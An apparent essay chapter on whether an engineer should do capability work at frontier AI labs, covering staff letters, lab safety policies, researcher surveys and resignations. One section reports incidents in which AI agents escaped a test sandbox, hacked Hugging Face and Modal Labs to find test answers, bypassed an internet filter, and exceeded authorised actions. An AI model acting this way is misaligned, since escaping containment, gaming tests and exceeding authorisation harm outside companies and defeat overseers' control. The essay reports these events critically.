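The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, though their hopes for it differed. They didn't ask for a pause, and nobody promised to stop work. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and worried that they might become excessive. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many signatories would accept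 any particular limit on their work.

The statement could still change what developers expect of each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one third. If a public statement raised its estimate from 25% to 40%, holding back would become its best choice. But a developer should raise its estimate only a little when a rival's staff support research into ways of slowing down, because they can support that research without the company slowing down at all.

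The companies' first responses were friendly but committed them to very little. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

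Altman went further in a podcast interview and said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The signatories probably didn't prompt this, since the interview came out on the day they published their statement and he was thinking about an accident at his own company.

The US government has not clearly taken up the request either. In late September it agreed with China to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks might eventually produce some of the tools the signatories want. The signatories' statement came before the talks, but that alone is no evidence that it caused them. A few days after the agreement, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI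 as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

### Accidents, test results and pauses at OpenAI

The accident was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. According to The Decoder, the agents used an unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, reached the internet, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

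OpenAI made three further decisions to hold back over the next ten weeks:

- **August:** The company announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.
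- **September:** An agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running a trained model.)
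- **Late September:** OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Accidents or test results seem to have prompted all of these decisions, though the evidence is better for some than for others. Reuters got the report about GPT-6.1 Astra second-hand, from the Wall Street Journal. Accounts of the September pause also differ, with the Associated Press linking it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. After its agents had attacked outsiders, OpenAI also had reason to pause to protect its reputation and limit its legal risk.

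The pauses only partly fit the first assumption. Shelving a release is a large step, but OpenAI also took smaller ones, stopping one type of training for two weeks and delaying one big run while other work continued. Managers need less evidence to slow down for two weeks than to cancel a project, so a modest warning may be enough to change what they do.

The second assumption holds up less well than the first. *Pacing the Frontier* described strong pressure on each company not to slow down alone, yet OpenAI paused unilaterally several times that summer and autumn. Those pauses don't show how long it would hold back if a rival were overtaking it, but an executive who says "we can't stop because the others won't" has to explain why OpenAI could pause for some weeks.

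Someone had to notice each problem, or build the monitor that detected it, and then convince other people that it was serious. A person in that position may have far more influence over a release than an engineer who improves training. Suppose a tester finds a fault that everyone else has a 30% chance of missing until after the launch, and that managers would delay the launch in 40% of cases if they knew about it. Her chance of changing the launch date is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, compared with 1 in 400 for the engineer who improved training in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but they differ so much because managers can usually replace one training improvement with another, while they can't act on a fault that nobody reports.

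The September incident happened during a training run, and the engineer would be working on training runs, so she might be the first to see a system doing something it shouldn't. If she uses this as a reason to take the job, she again has to compare herself with the next candidate. Suppose she would report such a problem 95% of the time, the next candidate would report it 80% of the time, and nobody else would notice it. If managers act on 40% of reports, hiring her raises the chance of a delay by 0.15 × 0.4 = 6 percentage points in those cases. She then has to multiply this by the chance that such a problem comes up while she works there, and weigh the result against the harm from her daily work of making training faster.

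Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), any employee can raise concerns about a possible violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results, with limits for very sensitive information. Some results are also supposed to halt development. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for instance, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. But the company's leaders make the final decision, so an employee who reports a result can't be sure that they will act on it.

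### Rules that depend on rivals

The same document, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, also covers what the company may do if a rival is less careful. If another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that this has really happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
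2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's provision turns the replacement argument into a company rule. Once a rival has made a danger available to everyone, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when OpenAI published it. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortens the provision to "we may adjust our requirements".

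The first condition leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 5.2%. The extra 0.2 percentage points would mean 0.002 × 5,000 = 10 more expected deaths a year. That increase is a fifth of the total risk before the rival's release, even though it looks small next to the rival's contribution.

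The third condition sets a minimum level for OpenAI's safeguards, but that level depends on the least careful developer. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI had a score of 80 when a rival released a system with a score of 40, OpenAI could go down to 41 as long as it met the other conditions. If every developer followed the same rule, no one could start the decline, since each could lower its safeguards only after another had, but a single developer without such a rule could start it.

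Anthropic changed its policy for a similar reason. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

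Anthropic's explanation is a version of the race defence, which holds that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", and that sentence remained in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By its own account, then, Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

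That makes the change harder to judge. A company that waits until a rival has overtaken it may act too late, so it is reasonable to prepare. But a company can expect almost anything of its rivals, and a forecast is much harder to check than a release. Anthropic may also have had reasons it didn't give, such as doubts that it could meet its old standards on time.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous without them, while Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the race experiment described earlier, OpenAI's rule is closest to a player who starts with Safe, and Anthropic's is closest to a player who waits to see Safe first. If every developer waited, none would take the precautions, even if all of them would rather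 be careful together. Anthropic also has a list of precautions it expects to take whatever the others do, so its rule is less passive than this comparison suggests.

Employees may find it easier in some ways to hold Anthropic to the new policy than to the old one. The company must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and show all full-time staff its plan for improving safety, which the public sees only in redacted form. But an engineer who joined because of the old promise has lost one of her reasons for working there, and she should ask whether she would accept the job today.

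These policies also show that a company can move a tipping threshold while approaching it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. In February, one threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. By July, Anthropic had replaced this with two tests. The first is whether a model could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether progress has reached twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. If progress has sped up since 2024, the second test is harder to meet than the old one. The few people who draft such definitions can have more influence over when stronger precautions begin than thousands of colleagues who sign a letter.

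### Cases that stay private

Reporters write about protests that get large or succeed, so the known cases probably make protest look more effective than it is. Suppose staff at AI companies organise 100 protests and 10 change a decision. If the press covers all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, half the protests the public hears about will have worked, although the true rate is one in ten.

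The bias can also go the other way. If an employee privately persuades her manager to drop a dangerous feature, there is no letter to record it, and neither she nor the company has much reason to publicise it. People who turn down a job or leave quietly are just as hard to count. If three engineers leave a team within a month and its next model comes out six weeks late, outsiders may not connect the two events, and the company may never learn why the engineers left.

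Companies could estimate the size of their buffers more directly than outsiders can, by comparing the schedules of projects that lost several engineers with those of similar projects that lost none. The comparison could still mislead them, because engineers may leave a project when they see that it is already in trouble.

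## What researchers believe and how they have decided

A few people have explained in public why they quit, stayed or joined, and many AI researchers have answered surveys about how dangerous the technology is. This evidence may help the engineer judge whether her fear of a catastrophe is unusual and see which arguments people have acted on, but it can't show whether the work is wrong.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

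AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About one in ten responded. After excluding people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

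In one question, respondents estimated how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. Researchers disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

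The mean may be a better guide than the median for calculating expected harm. If the engineer treats every answer as equally likely to be correct, she should use the mean. A few very high answers push it up, so she could use a lower figure if she has reason to distrust them. She also has to remember that the question covers more than extinction and sets no deadline.

The low response rate could have biased the results. If only 30% of nonrespondents would have given a figure of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% (0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%). AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly concerns the 2023 survey, argues that a large bias is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. So the 5% median probably isn't due only to people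 committed to AI safety, but this evidence doesn't show what people who ignored the invitation think.

A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no special knowledge of unprecedented events. AI Impacts accepts that their answers are rough guesses, but replies that the answers still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Most of the respondents don't work at frontier developers. According to Portfolio, these companies' staff are probably under-represented because the companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the engineer's former university colleagues think than of what her new colleagues would.

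### Whether to slow down, and who is responsible

Researchers who fear a catastrophe don't necessarily want AI progress to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Many researchers evidently accept a risk they consider serious, perhaps because they expect large benefits or doubt that extra time would help.

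These answers predate the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and almost 40% favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Even a random sample of 103 would give the 40% figure a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. The figure also comes from a different question, so it can't show that opinion has moved since 2024.

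Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If this is the Cybernews survey, the two figures are compatible, since only Sandle's would include people who want to stop.

The evidence on responsibility comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds in late 2025. They thought that if development continued as usual, each of 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That ranking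 doesn't show how much of a developer's responsibility falls on one engineer, and a person can think a company is responsible without thinking it wrong to work there.

The public, who would bear the risk, is less hopeful about AI than the experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. This matters for the problem of consent, because experts can't assume that the public would accept the same risks for the same benefits.

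### Rotblat and the German bomb

The best-known scientist to leave a dangerous project is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1944. He joined for a version of the race defence. He feared that Germany would build the bomb first and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its project, and he left because he no longer had a reason to take part.

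Anyone who relies on the race defence should be asked whether she would stop if her rivals did. Rotblat did stop, but most of his colleagues carried on. In a 1985 essay, he gave several explanations, including scientific curiosity, since some of them wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they discussed its use. He also cited the hope that the bomb would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and fear for their careers.

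His departure almost certainly didn't prevent the bombing of Hiroshima. It also couldn't lead his colleagues to resign too, because security officials told him not to discuss his reasons with them. If he was right to leave, the reason must be something other than the effect of his leaving, such as a refusal to take part in a wrong he could no longer justify.

The engineer can't simply copy him, because rival AI developers haven't given up. But his example suggests that she should decide before she starts which facts her reasons depend on. Otherwise, someone who joins because of a particular rival may find new reasons to stay when that rival falls behind.

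### Three departures from AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. By calling it an excuse, he seemed to admit that it doesn't settle the matter. Another researcher might also have taken several years longer, in which case Hinton's work brought AI forward by those years. A better defence is that he had thought AI more capable than people was decades away, so he could hardly have foreseen the danger as clearly as the engineer can now.

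Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly when it came close to AGI. He therefore doubted the fourth condition of the race defence, that a leading company will use its lead for safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed these agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. His refusal probably helped other people to speak, and a calculation of lost working hours would miss that effect.

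Jacob Coxon's case is closer to the engineer's, because he worked on pre-training. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

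Coxon thus rejected the race defence at a company that relies on it. He also asked researchers elsewhere whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for "different conditions". This appeal for joint action makes most sense if researchers are in an assurance game, where many would hold back if they expected others to. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, he wanted companies to coordinate and raised the possibility of temporary limits on AI's capabilities.

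Coxon's warning may matter far more than the loss of his work. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. If the warning delayed AI by one day, that would offset about 110 years of work by the average researcher in the earlier worked example, allowing for replacement, but there is no evidence that it did. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but he had already called for regulation. The next person to resign will probably get less attention, and someone who turns down a job offer may get none.

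### People who agree about the danger and stay

Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He also said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Financial Express reports that he later called the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees worry more. According to Nolan's account of his posts, he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

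Only the second of those reasons could morally justify the companies, and only if the conditions of the race defence hold. But Hubinger and Marks can agree with Coxon about the danger without leaving as he did, since their own work is meant to reduce it. Their candour also weakens the charge that respected safety researchers are complicit by making a reckless company look safe. It doesn't remove the charge, because a company that lets its staff criticise it may seem more trustworthy.

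SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. He said this in an interview published by the non-profit Palisade Research. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. By Nanda's standard, the engineer's good intentions wouldn't be enough unless faster training made AI safer in some way.

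Others in the series drew different conclusions. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they face a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. If he is right, an employee can't excuse her company's pace just by pointing to competition.

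These personal estimates aren't directly comparable, so averaging them wouldn't give a meaningful figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon in the statement it cites, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure covers ten years.

### Carlsmith's decision to join

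When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for Anthropic in November 2025, he explained his reasons in unusual detail. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify the risk. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to try to build it.

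He joined anyway, mainly because he thought he could do useful work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He raised the serious objection that most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. But he thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn how a frontier developer makes decisions after years of writing about them from outside.

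He also judged, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish the evidence, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. He recognised that a weakness of this comparison is having to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be doing safety research elsewhere, or there might be one fewer company in the race.

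One person who replied to Carlsmith online asked why he had taken shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, but decided to keep the shares for the time being because he could use the money for good causes and for himself and his family. He pointed out that a salary creates a similar conflict, and said he might give up the shares later.

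Another critic asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Carlsmith had said that such a time might come but hadn't given conditions. The critic quoted Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, who had answered a similar question in an interview. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he wouldn't set a fixed level of capability at which to stop, but would want to stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In unclear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act. That test is reasonable as a judgement about consequences, but it gives an employee little to hold the company to, because managers can nearly always say that nobody else would follow.

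A third critic asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it was safe. He replied that he was still thinking about what kind of public support a technology should need, and that he might sign later. The exchange shows that someone can support restraint in principle without supporting a particular proposal.

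Carlsmith's argument is of limited help to the engineer because he hopes to do good partly through his own work, while she would have to rely almost entirely on the company's. He says he is less sure about the good the company does than he would like to be.

### Researchers who doubt the danger or expect large benefits

Other researchers don't think a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology. He compares making a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one piece in the wrong place or order ruins the whole thing.

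Xing's objection lowers the probability of one route to extinction. It doesn't apply to routes that don't require a new virus, and people who fear superintelligence may reply that a system far more capable than a biologist would make fewer mistakes. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures. But being untestable doesn't make a prediction improbable, so the objection doesn't show that the risk is close to zero.

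A year's delay can't remove more risk than there is. An engineer who puts the whole risk of extinction at 0.05% must therefore think a delay would remove less than the earlier worked example's threshold of 0.075 percentage points. On that example's assumptions, she should conclude that faster AI does more good than harm, unless other dangers such as fraud or cyberattacks add enough harm to change the result.

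People can also expect large benefits while taking the risk seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from AI more capable than people were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Matthew Barnett acted on his argument for acceleration in 2025 by co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He sees capability work as a way of doing good, so he doesn't need to justify it by saying that someone else would do it anyway.

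Nolan reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability are inherently in conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They also hope that such models will work out how to make their successors safe. If so, faster training could help make AI safe sooner, which would give the engineer a stronger case. But they accept that failures become more serious as models become more powerful. A system that obeys 99.9% of the time may be more dangerous than one that obeys 99% of the time if its failures can do 100 times as much damage, because they are only ten times rarer.

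### What advisers tell applicants

80,000 Hours judges each job separately. In its guide, it says a job at a frontier developer may be the best option for some people, while other jobs may be extremely harmful. Its anonymous advisers disagree with one another. Anonymity let them speak without upsetting employers or friends, but it also makes their disagreement hard to weigh, because readers can't tell which of them earned their living from the work they were judging.

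*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against every job at a frontier developer. This simpler rule will sometimes rule out a good choice, but it may still be better than judging each case if people judge badly.

Suppose an engineer receives 100 job offers, of which 30 would do good and 70 would do harm of the same size. If she assesses each kind correctly 70% of the time, she accepts 21 good jobs and 21 harmful ones, so she does no better than if she had refused them all. If high pay leads her to mistake 40% of the harmful jobs for good ones, she accepts 28 harmful jobs. Even if she then recognises 90% of the good jobs, she accepts only 27 of them, so she would do slightly better to refuse every offer.

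A rule of always refusing is easier to defend for capability jobs than for safety jobs. If 60 of 100 safety jobs would do good, a researcher who tossed a coin to decide on each one would accept, on average, 30 good jobs and 20 harmful ones, which is better than refusing them all. A researcher who wants the benefits of both a rule and case-by-case judgment could refuse capability work by default and make an exception only if people with nothing to gain from it agree that she should.

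### Pay, company and who speaks

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in an interview that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania. Shares may be a stronger influence than salary, because their value depends on the company's success. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If a pause cut the company's value by a quarter, an employee with $4 million in shares would lose $1 million, which is two years' pay for someone earning $500,000 a year.

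In the discussion of Carlsmith's shares, an Anthropic employee said that when he argued for costly safety measures, he hardly thought about the value of his own shares. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. As a precaution, Carlsmith arranged his finances so that he could afford to leave. Doing the same would help the engineer too, particularly before she got used to the salary.

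Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. This makes Kokotajlo more credible, because he expected to lose most of his wealth, and to some extent Hubinger and Marks, who criticised their employer's readiness while working there. Huamani notes that sceptics see companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. That suspicion is more plausible when an executive warns of vague future dangers than when a researcher resigns and asks for limits on the product.

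People who warn about AI have interests as well. Safety organisations depend on donors who believe in the danger, and someone who resigns in protest may gain an audience, a book contract or a new job. These rewards are usually smaller than the salaries at frontier developers, but they give people a reason to warn about AI rather than build it.

Who gets interviewed is another source of bias. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, mostly heard from people who had something to say, and included a disproportionate number from safety teams. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The series is useful for learning what reasons people give, but not for estimating how many of their colleagues agree.

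A company's staff aren't a neutral sample either. Suppose that half of 100 qualified engineers think capability work is wrong. If 80% of that half and 10% of the other half turn it down, 55 engineers take the work, and only 10 of them, or 18%, think it is wrong. A newcomer who asked around would find that most of her colleagues approve, even though the original 100 were evenly divided.

A researcher's colleagues at an AI company might change her mind. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move suggested that having friends and colleagues who all believe something may distort judgement more than owning shares in the company does. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new employer, though he didn't want to promise that he would never come to agree with it.

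The same pressure exists outside the companies. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is well above the researchers' 10%, even though the researchers' question had no end date. The people at the meeting may know more about the danger, or they may have entered the field because they already feared it and then spent years among people who felt the same. An engineer whose friends are all in that circle might find it as hard to take the job as her future colleagues would find it to quit.
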